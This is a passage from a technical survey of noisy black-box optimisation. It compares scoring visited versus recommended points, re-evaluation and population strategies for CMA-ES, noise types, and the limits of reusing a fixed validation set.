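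$$ASR_n \approx \left(n^{-1/4} \cdot n^{-1/d}\right)^2 = n^{-1/2 - 2/d}.$$

In two dimensions, the slope on visited points is −3/2, which is better than any method can achieve in simple regret. The recommended point, which is what the user gets, improves with a slope of −1/2. The theorem behind this result assumes that the strategy converges at that rate and that its spread stays proportional to its distance from the optimum.

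Robust simple regret still has this loophole. An optimiser can evaluate each search point several times in a row and recommend it throughout. If one of these points is very good, it produces the required streak of good recommended points, and the score keeps that value for the rest of the run. Random search modified in this way would have a slope of about $-2/d$ in robust simple regret, although it recommends an arbitrary point at any moment. The modification only adds repeated evaluations, and their number grows too slowly to change the slope.

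These results show that scoring visited points overrates random exploration. One sentence in the paper's conclusion states that such testbeds underestimate algorithms with random exploration, but this contradicts the theorem on random search.

### An experiment in which the order inverts

Astete-Morales and colleagues also ran several of these methods on the noisy sphere in two dimensions, with a noise level of 0.3. They gave each method a million evaluations and averaged the results over 10 runs. They compared Shamir's and Fabian's methods with three evolution strategies, including UH-CMA-ES, a version of the widely used CMA-ES that adds noise handling.

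The two gradient methods reached a slope of about −1 in simple regret, while the evolution strategies did no better than −0.2 or −0.25 (the paper gives both figures). Ignoring constant factors, a slope of −1 reduces regret a millionfold over a million evaluations, while a slope of −0.25 reduces it only about thirtyfold. When the same methods were scored on visited points, the ranking reversed and the gradient methods came last.

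The experiment is small, and its setup favoured such a reversal. It used a single smooth function on which gradient methods work very well, and in two dimensions random variation often lands close to the optimum. But the experiment shows that the choice of scored point can reverse a comparison without any change to the algorithms or the noise.

### Stopping at the first visit to the optimum

On problems with a finite number of candidates, theorists often use another form of best-visited scoring, the first hitting time, which is the number of evaluations until the algorithm first visits the optimum. *Evaluating Noisy Optimisation Algorithms* (Lucas, Liu and Pérez-Liébana, 2017) tested how much this measure overstates an algorithm's performance.

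The main test problem was OneMax, in which a candidate is a string of ten bits and its true value is the number of ones. Each evaluation added normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. The experiments compared a hill climber, which flips one random bit, with the (1+1)-EA, an evolutionary algorithm with one parent and one child, which flips each bit with probability 1/10. Both algorithms evaluate the old and new strings $r$ times each and keep the new one if its average is at least as high.

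Lucas and colleagues ran the algorithm 10,000 times for each setting, with $r$ between 1 and 50, and allowed 500 evaluations per run. Under one rule, a run stopped and counted as a success as soon as the algorithm visited the optimum. Under the other, the algorithm used all 500 evaluations and succeeded only if its current string at the end was the optimum. The table gives the best success rate under each rule, with the best $r$ in brackets.

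| Algorithm | Stop at first visit | Return an answer at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Hill climber | 97.44% ($r = 1$) | 65.44% ($r = 7$) |
| (1+1)-EA | 85.61% ($r = 1$) | 38.98% ($r = 5$) |

The hill climber wins under both rules, but the best number of re-evaluations differs between them. Earlier analyses based on the first visit had concluded that re-evaluation was useless on this problem, and a user who skipped it as a result would have done badly.

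The hill climber's chance of ending on the optimum can be calculated. With $r = 1$, a comparison between two strings that differ in one bit is right 76 per cent of the time. So after the algorithm has last tried a given bit, that bit is a one with probability 0.76, whatever it was before. In 250 comparisons the algorithm will almost certainly have tried all ten bits, so it ends on the optimum with probability $0.76^{10}$, or about 6 per cent. It visits the optimum in 97 per cent of runs but usually moves off it again. With $r = 7$, comparisons are right 97 per cent of the time, but the budget allows only about 36 of them, so some bits may never be tried. Allowing for this, the same calculation gives a success rate of about 65 per cent, which agrees with the measured rate.

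Lucas and colleagues found an even larger drop on a second problem, modelled on tuning a game-playing program. They read the ten bits as a number between 0 and 1023, and the program's probability of winning each game is that number divided by 1023. Each evaluation returns only a win or a loss. The hill climber's best success rate fell from 28.67 to 1.14 per cent, and that of the (1+1)-EA from 19.56 to 1 per cent. These figures exaggerate the practical loss, because the second-best string counts as a failure even though it wins 99.9 per cent of its games and so has a simple regret close to zero.

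Counting visits to the optimum can also mislead when choosing settings for a single algorithm. *Efficient Noisy Optimisation with the Sliding Window Compact Genetic Algorithm* (2017) reports both visits to the optimum and the quality of the recommended strings on a noisy OneMax problem. With a window size of 6, the algorithm visited the optimum in all 100 trials, and its recommended strings had an average quality of 0.9853, where 1 is perfect. With a window size of 40, it never visited the optimum in three trials, but the average quality was higher, at 0.9897.

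### How COCO scores a noisy run

COCO is the most prominent benchmark in this dispute. It measures runtime as the number of evaluations until a quality indicator first reaches a target value. For functions without noise, this indicator is the best value so far. Astete-Morales and colleagues note that the first version of COCO did not distinguish between search points and recommended points, so it could not measure simple regret.

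Hansen and colleagues give several reasons for using runtimes. Runtimes let researchers make statements such as "algorithm A is seven times faster than algorithm B". Comparing regret after a fixed budget doesn't support such statements, because halving the regret may be easy on one function and very hard on another. Runtimes also mean the same thing on every function, so researchers can combine them across a collection of functions. And since the budget is not fixed in advance, researchers can compare short and long experiments up to the length of the shorter one.

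For noisy functions, Hansen and colleagues described a different indicator in 2016. After $t$ evaluations it looks at the most recent

$$\left\lceil \tfrac{1}{2} (\ln(t+3))^2 \right\rceil$$

solutions, which may be either evaluated or recommended ones, and takes the 1st percentile of their function values. They added that this feature would be available only in the new implementation of the platform. It resembles robust simple regret in its use of a slowly growing window, but it is much more lenient. The window holds 11 solutions after a hundred evaluations, 43 after ten thousand and 96 after a million. The 1st percentile of fewer than a hundred values is in effect the lowest one. If the indicator uses evaluated solutions, a single lucky visit to the target is therefore enough, just as with the best-visited score.

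The COCO interface also signals when a run has reached its final target. According to Hansen and colleagues, an algorithm can use this signal to stop "without changing the performance assessment in any way". This is true for a score that depends only on the first visit. On a noisy function, however, the signal reveals information about the true objective that no user would have, and stopping on it is the rule that Lucas and colleagues criticised.

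Halim and colleagues decided against COCO for their July 2026 comparison because, they write, the platform tracks only the best solution encountered, not the one the algorithm proposes. They add that COCO's developers have acknowledged this limitation but, as far as the team knows, have not updated the platform to remove it. Halim and colleagues instead scored the solution that each algorithm ranked first in every generation. One competitor, OPL-CMA-ES, recommends a weighted average of its population, so they scored that average, even though the algorithm may not have evaluated it.

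The choice of which point to score affects many published results. COCO's online archive holds 45 algorithm data sets for the noisy functions, compared with more than 250 for the main noise-free collection.

### What other benchmarks score

The name of a measure does not always show which point it scores. Chew and colleagues call their main measure simple regret, but they compute it from the best true value among all points visited so far, which is the measure defined above as approximate simple regret. Their appendix repeats the comparisons with two other measures. One uses the true value of the point with the best observed value. The other, which they call inference regret, uses the true value of the point that the method's fitted model predicts to be best.

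The first alternative gave almost the same curves as the main measure, because the noise was small compared with the differences between candidates. Scoring by inference regret also left most conclusions unchanged, but not all. One task was to choose how to divide a language model's training among 32 processors. A method called cKG, which was given prior knowledge about such training, did best when scored on the points visited, but two other methods did best on inference regret. This is surprising because cKG chooses its evaluations by their expected effect on the final recommendation.

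Chew and colleagues had no noise-free values for their experiments on real language models, so they had to rank the methods by the best observed value. They tested how reliable such rankings are on an emulator, where they could compute both the best-visited and the best-observed score. They split ten runs of each method into two groups of five and ranked the methods within each group. The average rank correlation between the two groups was 0.71 when methods were ranked by the best-visited score and 0.51 when they were ranked by the best-observed score. They note that the upward bias of the best observed value can exceed the real differences between methods.

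Best-observed scoring is even more plainly flawed when there are several objectives, such as cost and speed, because noise alone can improve the score. In this setting, an optimiser returns a set of solutions with estimated values, and the user picks one. In *Performance Metrics for Multi-Objective Optimisation Algorithms Under Noise*, Branke (2023) took a fixed set of solutions and added increasing amounts of noise to their reported values. A standard metric computed from those values, where lower is better, improved from 12.7 to 7.1 as the noise grew. Branke's alternative simulates a user who picks a solution from the reported values, then scores that solution's true value. This metric worsened from 13.0 to 13.4 because the noise misled the simulated user more often. For a single objective, Branke considers the choice of metric straightforward and recommends the true value of the solution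 the algorithm returns.

Without noise the distinction matters much less. Chen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Agentic BBO*, introduced AgenticBBO-Bench in October 2026 to compare language-model agents with conventional optimisers on 77 tasks, from test functions to chip design. The benchmark treats each observed value as the exact objective. With $y^*_j$ for the best value observed after $j$ new evaluations, $B$ for the budget, and $q$ for a function that puts different tasks on a common scale, the score is

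$$S = 0.7 \cdot \frac{1}{B}\sum_{j=1}^{B} q(y^*_j) + 0.3 \cdot q(y^*_B).$$

Most of the score thus depends on how early a method finds good values. The test functions have no noise, so the best observed point is also the best visited one, and any sensible optimiser would recommend it. On tasks with noisy evaluations, the same formula would reward lucky observations throughout the run, because $y^*_j$ never falls.

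*Depth over Fidelity in Fixed-Budget Noisy Evolution Strategies* (2026) follows the definition used in theory and scores the expected simple regret of the point the algorithm returns at the end of its budget.

| Benchmark or study | Observed values | What is scored |
|---|---|---|
| COCO, noisy functions | Noisy | Evaluations until the first visit to a target, according to Halim and colleagues' account |
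| Chew and colleagues, emulators | Noisy | True value of the best visited point |
| Chew and colleagues, real models | Noisy | Best observed value |
| Chen and colleagues | Treated as exact | Best observed value, during the run and at the end |
| Halim and colleagues | Noisy | True value of the recommended point in every generation |
| *Depth over Fidelity* | Noisy | True value of the recommended point at the end |

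### The case for scoring visited points, and the reply

The best-visited score has practical advantages. It never gets worse during a run, so the first time it reaches a target is well defined and a benchmark can stop the run there. It works with any optimiser, even older software that does not report a recommended point after every evaluation. It also measures the search separately from the final choice. For example, the hill climber on OneMax with $r = 1$ is good at reaching the optimum but bad at staying there, and a score based only on its final answer would not show this.

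The main objection to the best-visited score is that it never gets worse only because the benchmark picks the best point afterwards, using true values that the user does not have. A user cannot benefit from a good point that the optimiser failed to recognise. Asking for a recommended point is not hard, since users have to take some point from the optimiser at the end anyway. If a method has no rule for choosing one, the benchmark can take the point with the best observed value, as random search does. The best-visited score is still a useful diagnostic alongside simple regret. If a method visits much better points than it recommends, its developers should work on the final choice, for example by reserving part of the budget to re-evaluate the leading candidates.

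Runtimes are harder to settle, because an optimiser's recommended point may reach the target by luck and then get worse, so the first success does not mean that the problem is solved. Astete-Morales and colleagues looked for a regret that would agree with simple regret and never increase, but did not find a satisfactory one. Lucas and colleagues prefer to fix the budget and score the returned solution, but this does not show how many times faster one method is than another. A benchmark could recover much of that comparison by averaging simple regret over many runs and reporting how many evaluations the average takes to fall below the target and stay there. A single lucky visit would then have little effect on the result, but every run would have to use the full budget, even after reaching the target.

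## How the amount and kind of noise reorder methods

An optimiser that works from noisy evaluations has to divide its budget between evaluating new points, which widens the search, and repeating evaluations of known points, which shows which of them are really good. For methods A and B above, one evaluation per point was better until the noise was about as large as the spread of the true values, after which four were better. Most optimisers also use earlier results to decide where to search next, so repeats leave them fewer chances to move. Most of the studies below minimise, so lower values are better unless stated otherwise.

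### New points or repeated evaluations

Evaluating each candidate repeatedly reduces the number of generations CMA-ES can run on a fixed budget. In each generation, this method draws a population of candidates from a normal distribution and ranks them by observed value. It then moves the centre of the distribution towards the better half and adjusts the distribution's width and shape. In 40 dimensions the default population is 15, so a budget of 4,000 evaluations allows 266 generations, or only 26 if the method evaluates every candidate ten times.

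In return, the ranking becomes more reliable. Suppose two candidates differ in true value by $\Delta$, the noise is normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, and each candidate gets $k$ evaluations. The chance that their averages come out in the wrong order is

$$\Phi\left(-\frac{\Delta\sqrt{k}}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Twice the noise therefore requires four times as many evaluations for the same reliability, and so does half the gap.

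The gaps in true value between the points being compared usually shrink during a run. For example, an optimiser on the sphere function might compare a point at distance $r$ from the optimum with one 10 per cent closer, under constant noise of standard deviation 0.3. At $r = 1$ the gap is 0.19, which is twice the standard error of the estimated difference after 20 evaluations of each point. At $r = 0.1$ the gap is 0.0019, and the same reliability takes about 200,000 evaluations of each. The best balance between evaluating new points and repeating old ones therefore depends on both the noise level and how far the search has progressed.

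### How the main families respond

**Explicit averaging** evaluates each candidate several times and ranks candidates by their average score. The simplest version uses a fixed number of repeats. Others give more repeats to candidates with more variable results, or increase the number as the search proceeds. RA-CMA-ES adapts the number between generations by splitting the evaluations into two halves, computing the next step from each, and adding repeats if the two steps are poorly correlated.

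Halim and colleagues' CR-CMA-ES concentrates repeat evaluations on the candidates that matter for selection. It evaluates each of 20 candidates three times and compares every pair with Welch's t-test, which checks whether two means differ without assuming equal variances. It then re-evaluates only the candidates in the top half and those statistically tied with them, and repeats the tests. It stops when no ties with the top half remain or the tied candidates have used up their allowance of evaluations. The allowance averages 30 evaluations per candidate at first, with more for noisier candidates. If more than half the population is still tied at the end of a generation, the allowance grows by 20 per cent.

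**Larger populations** spread the same number of evaluations over more candidates. Halim and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Ahrari and colleagues that gave each generation 1,024 evaluations, with splits ranging from 1,024 candidates evaluated once each to four candidates evaluated 256 times each. A large population reduces the effect of noise because the new centre is a weighted average of many selected candidates, so the errors in choosing them partly cancel. The 2023 study found that this advantage depends on a steep objective, symmetry around the optimum, and noise that is equally strong everywhere. OPL-CMA-ES, a method of this type, re-evaluates some candidates to measure how much their ranks change, and enlarges the population if they change a lot.

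**Smaller learning rates** shorten each step without changing the population size. The centre moves only part of the way towards the position indicated by the latest ranking, so errors average out over successive generations. LRA-CMA-ES adjusts these rates to keep the signal-to-noise ratio of its updates near a target. In Wang and Lu's experiments for *Depth over Fidelity in Fixed-Budget Noisy Evolution Strategies*, this could reduce the centre's learning rate to about 0.04, so covering the same distance takes many more generations.

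**Gaussian-process models** pool evaluations of neighbouring points. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which the values at nearby points are correlated. With a prior mean of zero, its prediction at $x$ after the observations $\mathbf{y}$ is

$$\mu(x) = k(x)^T (K + \Sigma)^{-1}\mathbf{y}.$$

The vector $k(x)$ holds the covariances between $x$ and the evaluated points, $K$ holds the covariances among those points, and $\Sigma$ holds the noise variances on its diagonal. Observations get more weight when they are less noisy and closer to $x$.

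For example, suppose the true values have a variance of 1 and the noise has a variance of 4. One evaluation of a point reduces the uncertainty about its true value to a variance of 0.80, and four evaluations reduce it to 0.50. One evaluation at each of four neighbours, with correlations of 0.9 among all five true values, reduces it to 0.58. Evaluating the neighbours therefore gives the model most of the benefit of averaging and also reduces the uncertainty about four other points.

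A common rule for choosing the next point is expected improvement, the average amount by which a point would beat the current best, counting the cases where it would not as zero. With noise, nobody knows the true value of the current best. Some versions of the rule use the best observed value. Picheny, Wagner and Ginsbourger pointed out in a 2013 benchmark that this value can vary a lot by chance. Other versions use the model's highest prediction as if it were exact.

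Zhou, Ma and Blaschko (2023), in *A Corrected Expected Improvement Acquisition Function Under Noisy Observations*, replace this supposedly exact value with an uncertain one. Here higher values are better. If $x^+$ is the current best point, the uncertainty that matters is the variance of the difference between the two true values:

$$\tilde\sigma^2(x) = \sigma^2(x) + \sigma^2(x^+) - 2\,\mathrm{cov}(x, x^+).$$

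Suppose the model predicts the same value at $x$ and $x^+$, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. The usual formula gives an expected improvement of 0.20 wherever $x$ lies. If $x$ is a close neighbour whose error has a correlation of 0.95 with the error at $x^+$, the corrected figure is only 0.06, because the two points are probably about equally good. For a distant point with no correlation it is 0.28, so the correction makes the search less local.

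On four test functions, over 15 runs of 150 iterations, the corrected criterion did better than the usual one. On one of them, a similarly corrected version of another criterion did slightly better still.

### Constant noise and noise that depends on the candidate

Halim and colleagues tested how much the type of noise matters. They used ten functions in ten dimensions, five with a single valley and five with many, and divided each by the typical value of the best candidate in a random first generation. After this scaling, the best candidate typically starts at a value of 1, and the optimum has a value of 0.

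Each function was tested with five types of normal noise, at levels $c = 0.3$ and $c = 1$. Constant noise has size $c$ everywhere. Proportional noise has size $cf$, where $f$ is the rescaled true value, so it disappears at the optimum. Inverse noise has size $c|1-f|$ and, in the later part of a search, is strongest near the optimum. Middle noise has size $c|0.5-f|$ and disappears at $f = 0.5$. The fifth type rises and falls in waves as $f$ changes. Each method had 100,000 evaluations per run and 31 runs per problem.

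The table compares OPL-CMA-ES, which enlarges its population, with CR-CMA-ES, which repeats evaluations selectively. Each cell gives the number of functions on which OPL-CMA-ES was significantly better, the number with no significant difference, and the number on which CR-CMA-ES was significantly better. Both methods had to stay inside the search box.

| Type of noise | $c = 0.3$ | $c = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
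| Constant | 7 / 1 / 2 | 8 / 0 / 2 |
| Inverse | 7 / 1 / 2 | 6 / 0 / 4 |
| Middle | 7 / 1 / 2 | 0 / 4 / 6 |
| Proportional | 2 / 4 / 4 | 0 / 1 / 9 |
| Waves | 0 / 2 / 8 | 0 / 1 / 9 |

Halim and colleagues describe testing with only constant noise as the usual practice. On such a benchmark, OPL-CMA-ES would have won by 15 functions to 4, but across all five noise types CR-CMA-ES wins by 48 to 37. Under middle noise, changing only the noise level reverses the result.

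Constant and inverse noise give similar results at $c = 0.3$, as expected, because inverse noise approaches the constant $c$ near the optimum. Halim and colleagues explain the poor results of OPL-CMA-ES elsewhere by its ranking of single noisy evaluations, which can draw the population towards noisy regions. Suppose one region has a true value of 0.2 and noise of standard deviation 0.1, and another has a true value of 1 and noise of standard deviation 1. The lowest of 20 evaluations averages about 0.01 in the first region and −0.87 in the second, so the worse region seems to contain the best candidate. In a one-dimensional test with wave noise, OPL-CMA-ES moved into a region of high noise, while a genetic algorithm with the selective ranking found the optimum.

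The same study compared that genetic algorithm, which re-evaluates candidates selectively, with a version that evaluates every candidate 30 times. Under constant, inverse and middle noise, selective re-evaluation was significantly better in 9 of 60 cases. Under proportional and wave noise, it was better in 33 of 40. Choosing which candidates to re-evaluate evidently helps when evaluations of some candidates are much noisier than others.

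Some details favour the proposed method. Halim and colleagues chose one of its settings after trying four values on the same test problems, but left most of the competitors' settings unchanged. The rankings also depend heavily on whether methods can leave the search box. RA-CMA-ES was second-worst overall when it could leave the box and third-best when it could not, partly because one function has optima exactly on the boundary. Without the box, the comparison in the table under inverse noise at $c = 1$ changes from 6–4 in favour of OPL-CMA-ES to 7–1 against it.

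### More generations or more reliable rankings

Wang and Lu argue for using a small budget in the opposite way. They evaluate most candidates once, which preserves the number of generations, and allow for the unreliable ranking when they compute the next step. Ordinary CMA-ES weights each candidate by its observed rank. Their method, RB-PEM, estimates the average weight each candidate would receive if the noise were drawn again many times.

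In each generation, the method evaluates every candidate once and re-evaluates at most one of them. It adds the differences between repeated values to a pool of typical errors, which grows over the run. It then fits a simple model to the population, adds errors from the pool to the model's predictions, and ranks the results. It repeats this simulated ranking 32 times without new evaluations and averages the weights each candidate receives. If every candidate in the top half got the same weight and the rest got none, a candidate that reached the top half in 24 of the 32 rankings would get three quarters of the full weight.

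Wang and Lu prove that, with exact average weights, this leaves the average step unchanged and removes the random variation that noise adds to it. The variation does harm where the objective curves upwards, because a deviation in one direction then raises the objective more than an equal deviation in the other direction lowers it. On the quadratic $\tfrac12\|x\|^2$, the variation raises the expected objective value by exactly half the variance of the step.

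They tested the method on all thirty noisy BBOB functions, in 10, 20 and 40 dimensions, and scored the true value of the recommended point. To measure how badly noise disturbs a ranking, they evaluated the same $\lambda$ candidates twice and compared each candidate's two ranks, $r_i$ and $r_i'$:

$$P = \frac{1}{\lambda^2}\sum_{i=1}^{\lambda} |r_i - r_i'|.$$

Identical rankings give a value of 0, and two unrelated rankings give about 1/3 on average. Fourteen of the functions had values between 0 and 0.15. Another fifteen had values between 0.30 and 0.35, so on those fifteen the two rankings agreed hardly better than chance.

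With 100 evaluations per dimension, RB-PEM beat ordinary CMA-ES on 68.1 per cent of the problems built from these fifteen functions, but on only 35.3 per cent of the others. On function 110 in 40 dimensions, RB-PEM's median regret was about 2.5 times lower than that of CMA-ES, while that of UH-CMA-ES, which handles noise by re-evaluating, was three times higher. On function 129, all three methods performed equally well. Without re-evaluations, RB-PEM still beat CMA-ES on 66 per cent of the unstable problems in 40 dimensions, so its advantage comes mainly from the weights.

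The thirty functions divide into stable and unstable almost exactly by noise type. In the 2009 definitions, the severe functions come in sets of three, one each with Gaussian, uniform and Cauchy noise. The fifteen unstable functions are all the severe Gaussian and uniform ones except 107. The fourteen stable ones are the six moderate functions and all eight with severe Cauchy noise. Severe Cauchy noise leaves four evaluations in five unchanged apart from a constant shift. "Severe" noise can therefore greatly change a ranking or hardly affect it. Wang and Lu set function 107 aside because they attribute its instability to steps in the landscape, but 107 is the sphere from the worked example above and has no steps.

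Because the two groups need different methods, Wang and Lu also tested a rule that measures $P$ first and uses RB-PEM only if $P$ is at least 0.12. In 40 dimensions, the measurement takes 30 of the 4,000 evaluations. The rule won 65.2 per cent of the comparisons with CMA-ES on the unstable functions and 47.4 per cent on the others.

### When re-evaluating the current best does harm

Re-evaluation can hurt even without a tight budget. It can hurt the (1+1)-EA from the OneMax experiments, for example, on LeadingOnes, where the aim is to maximise a string's true value, the number of ones before the first zero in its $n$ bits. Noise here acts on the string rather than the score. With a probability called the noise rate, the evaluation scores a copy of the string with one random bit flipped.

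Mathematicians usually assume that the algorithm re-evaluates its current string at every comparison, so that one lucky score cannot block progress for long. With strings of $n$ bits, this version tolerates noise rates only up to the order of $(\log n)/n^2$. For 100 bits, ignoring constant factors, that is about one disturbed evaluation in 2,000. A 2024 proof shows that if the algorithm instead evaluates each string once and keeps the score, it can tolerate a constant noise rate, however long the string.

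A rough calculation explains the difference. A mutation extends the row of leading ones with probability about $1/n$, so progress per step is of order $1/n$. If noise flips an early bit when the algorithm re-evaluates a good string, the string looks bad, and a copy that really is bad can replace it, with a loss of order $n$ bits. With a noise rate of $q$, the expected loss per step is of order $qn$, which exceeds the progress once $q$ is well above $1/n^2$.

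If the algorithm keeps a string's old score, one unlucky evaluation cannot displace a good string. The stored score may be too high, but the string is then only one bit flip away from a string whose true score is that high, and mutation can make that flip. This argument depends on the noise model, because normally distributed noise could produce a stored score higher than any string's true score. On OneMax with such noise, Lucas and colleagues found that the hill climber did best with seven evaluations per string.

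### Evidence that the order can stay the same

By contrast, severe BBOB noise changed the overall results little when Song and colleagues compared Google's optimiser, Vizier, with six other packages. Each run had 100 evaluations. For each competitor, they divided the number of evaluations Vizier needed to reach a target value by the number the competitor needed, then took the logarithm. They took the median over many targets, limited each value to between −2 and 2, and plotted the distribution over all functions and noise types.

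They suggested this was because normalising the observed values keeps rankings stable. Vizier, for example, replaces all values worse than the median with values spread like the lower half of a normal distribution. This limits the influence of extremely bad outliers, which severe Gaussian noise often produces because it multiplies some values by ten or more.

However, normalisation alone cannot explain a stable ranking. Rescaling that preserves order does not correct any errors in that order. CMA-ES already uses only ranks, yet Wang and Lu still found rankings close to chance on many functions from the same suite. Normalisation can still stop a few extreme values from distorting a fitted model. Switching it off in some of the packages would test its effect directly, but Song and colleagues do not report such a test.

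The scoring may also have made the results less sensitive to noise. Song and colleagues scored the best true value among the points visited, so a method lost nothing if it failed to recognise its best point. Their measure compares speeds as ratios, so it does not change if noise makes every method three times slower. They note that small differences in the path of a search generally do not affect the measure. A plot over all functions can also keep its shape while individual functions change places.

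### What separates the cases

Noise is most likely to change the order of methods that respond to it differently. All the packages in the Vizier comparison use Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical model from the evaluations so far, and most use Gaussian processes. Noise probably worsens their results by similar amounts, which would tend to leave their order unchanged. By contrast, Halim and colleagues compared a method that enlarges its population with one that repeats evaluations, and Wang and Lu compared methods that differed up to tenfold in their number of generations.

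The evaluation budget also matters. Wang and Lu mostly used 100 to 500 evaluations per dimension, and methods that re-evaluated heavily lost because they had too few generations to approach the optimum. Halim and colleagues allowed 10,000 per dimension, enough for long runs in which a method can also distinguish close candidates. The difference in budget may explain why re-evaluation did badly in the first study and well in the second, but the methods, functions and noise also differed, and neither team varied the budget over the whole range.

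More noise does not always increase the differences between methods. Wang and Lu trained a small neural network to recognise the digit 0 and controlled the noise through the number of images per evaluation. With all 256 images there was no noise, and a version of their switching rule that reuses the initial measurements tied with CMA-ES in 48 of 50 runs. That version beat CMA-ES in 76 per cent of runs with 16 images, but in only 54 per cent with four images, the noisiest setting. Zhou and colleagues expect the differences between Gaussian-process criteria to become negligible when observations are extremely noisy, because the model is then uncertain about the objective under any criterion.

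### What a noise level means

Papers specify noise in ways that are hard to convert into one another.

| Experiment | Stated noise level | Near the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, sphere in three dimensions | Standard deviation of 20 | Unchanged |
| Zhou and colleagues, four test functions | Standard deviation of up to 10% of the function's range | Does not vanish |
| Halim and colleagues, constant noise | 0.3 or 1 times a typical early value | Unchanged |
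| Halim and colleagues, proportional noise | 0.3 or 1 times the current true value | Vanishes |
| BBOB, severe Gaussian noise | Random factor, often above 2.7 or below 0.37 | Vanishes |

An absolute noise level means little without the scale of the function. The three-dimensional sphere function, centred at zero, never exceeds 3 when each coordinate runs from −1 to 1, so noise of 20 hides it completely. If the coordinates run from −50 to 50, the function reaches 7,500 and the same noise is minor for most of the search.

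Setting the noise level relative to the function's range solves this only in part, because the range often depends on very poor points in the corners of the search space, which no optimiser visits after the first few steps. On that larger sphere, 10 per cent of the range is 750, which is the true value of a point 27 units from the optimum. An optimiser could hardly distinguish any two points within that distance of the optimum by evaluating each once. Halim and colleagues avoid this problem by scaling the noise to the best value in a random first generation. Their level of 0.3 corresponds to about 28,000 in the original units of one function and about 6 in those of another.

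If the optimum has the value zero, noise proportional to the true value shrinks to zero as the search approaches it. In the earlier comparison between points at distances $r$ and $0.9r$, proportional noise with a standard deviation of $0.3f$ requires about 17 evaluations of each point at every distance, because the gap and the noise shrink together. Constant noise required a similar number at $r = 1$, 20, but 200,000 at $r = 0.1$, so it makes the end of the search much harder.

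The noise disappears at the optimum because the optimal value is set to zero. If 100 were added to every true value and the noise were proportional to the total, its standard deviation at the optimum would be 30. Real objectives rarely have an optimum of exactly zero. In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues measured the error rate of compressed neural networks on 20 to 50 random images. For a network with a true error rate of 30 per cent, the measured rate has a standard error of 6 to 10 percentage points. The score of the best achievable network has a similar kind of noise unless that network makes no errors.

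Halim and colleagues define the size of their proportional noise as a variance, but they also state that the signal-to-noise ratio is then the same everywhere, which is true only if the size is a standard deviation. At $c = 1$ and a true value of 0.0001, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.0001 if the formula gives the standard deviation, but 0.01, a hundred times the true value, if it gives the variance.

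The search depends directly on how large the noise is relative to the differences between the candidates the optimiser is currently comparing. This ratio depends on the optimiser, since a method that takes small steps compares more similar candidates. Measuring the noise at a single point can therefore mislead. Wang and Lu built 54 problems in which the noise was zero at the starting point and grew with distance from it. A test of the variance at that point never detected any noise, while the disagreement between repeated rankings exceeded the threshold on 49 problems. Choosing the method by ranking disagreement gave the better result on 39 of the 54.

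A method may even need noise. Cauwet and Teytaud (2016), in *Noisy Optimization*, describe an algorithm that never uses the size of an observed value, only which of two points looked better. In one dimension it evaluates the points 1 and −1 many times on the function $(x - x^*)^2$, where the optimum $x^*$ lies between them. With normal noise of standard deviation $b$, the point 1 looks better with probability

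$$\Phi\left(\frac{\sqrt{8}\,x^*}{b}\right).$$

The algorithm counts how often the point 1 wins a comparison and uses that frequency to solve for $x^*$. If $x^* = 0.1$ and the noise level is $b = 1$, the point 1 wins 61 per cent of the comparisons. If $b = 0.05$, it wins almost all of them, as it would if $x^*$ were 0.3, so the count no longer distinguishes the two positions. In two-dimensional experiments with a version for general quadratic functions, regret fell at the best possible rate under strong noise, but the algorithm stalled near the optimum under weak noise. Cauwet and Teytaud show that gradually widening the limits on the algorithm's estimates fixes this for large budgets.

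A ranking of methods therefore applies to the noise level, noise type and budget at which it was measured. To choose a method for a particular task, one can evaluate a few dozen typical candidates twice, see how much their order changes, and look for benchmark results where repeated evaluations change the order by a similar amount. Showing that a method is better in general requires varying the level and type of noise and reporting the results for each condition separately, because a total over all conditions depends on how many of each the benchmark contains.

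## When the proxy is a finite validation set

Evaluating candidates twice shows how noisy the scores are, but it cannot detect fixed error, which is the same both times. One of the most common sources of fixed error is a reused validation set, the examples that developers keep out of training and use to compare models. Each model's sampling error stays the same as long as the examples do.

### Repeating an evaluation stops helping

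With noise of standard deviation 2, method B from the earlier example (25 points, four evaluations each) beat method A (100 points, one evaluation each) by 1.39 to 1.12. Now suppose each point's error is fixed and independent of the other points' errors, still with standard deviation 2. A's result stays at 1.12 because A never repeats an evaluation. B gets the same number all four times it evaluates a point, so the standard deviation of its error stays at 2 and the true value of its chosen point falls to $1.965/\sqrt{5} = 0.88$. A wins again because it tried more points.

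Many proxies contain both kinds of error. If a share $\varphi$ of the error variance is fixed, B's averages have an error variance of $4\varphi + (1-\varphi) = 1 + 3\varphi$, and its chosen point has a true value of

$$\frac{1.965}{\sqrt{2+3\varphi}}.$$

This falls below A's 1.12 once $\varphi$ exceeds about 0.36, so B can do worse than A even when most of the error is noise. B can recover its advantage only by using new examples for its repeats.

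Assuming that candidates' evaluation errors are independent is pessimistic here, because candidates scored on the same examples share part of their error, and the shared part does not affect their ranking. The comparison between two candidates depends only on the examples that exactly one of them gets right. If these make up a fraction $q$ of all examples, and the true accuracies differ by $\Delta$, the measured difference on $N$ examples has variance $(q - \Delta^2)/N$. For two equally accurate models with $q = 0.1$, the standard error of the difference on 100 examples is 3.2 percentage points. It would be 5.7 points if two models with 80 per cent accuracy made their mistakes independently.

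Another weakness of a fixed set is that an optimiser can use the scores to learn about individual examples. Suppose the task is predicting 1,000 random yes-or-no labels, so that no rule can be right more than half the time on new examples. The best of 1,000 random rules scores about 55 per cent on the set. But an optimiser can reverse every rule that scored below 50 per cent and then let all 1,000 rules vote on each example. The majority vote scores about 79 per cent on the same set, but still 50 per cent on new examples.

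*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) examines this risk for AI agents that do machine-learning research. The agent trains a model, gets feedback from one validation set, decides what to try next, and finally reports its best model and that model's validation loss. The gap between this loss and the true loss could in principle be large, and the paper tries to explain through compression why it stays small in practice.

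A standard argument shows why short descriptions help. There are at most $2^b$ solutions that $b$ bits can describe. With 95 per cent probability, none of them has a validation accuracy that exceeds its true accuracy by more than

$$\sqrt{\frac{b \ln 2 + \ln 20}{2N}}.$$

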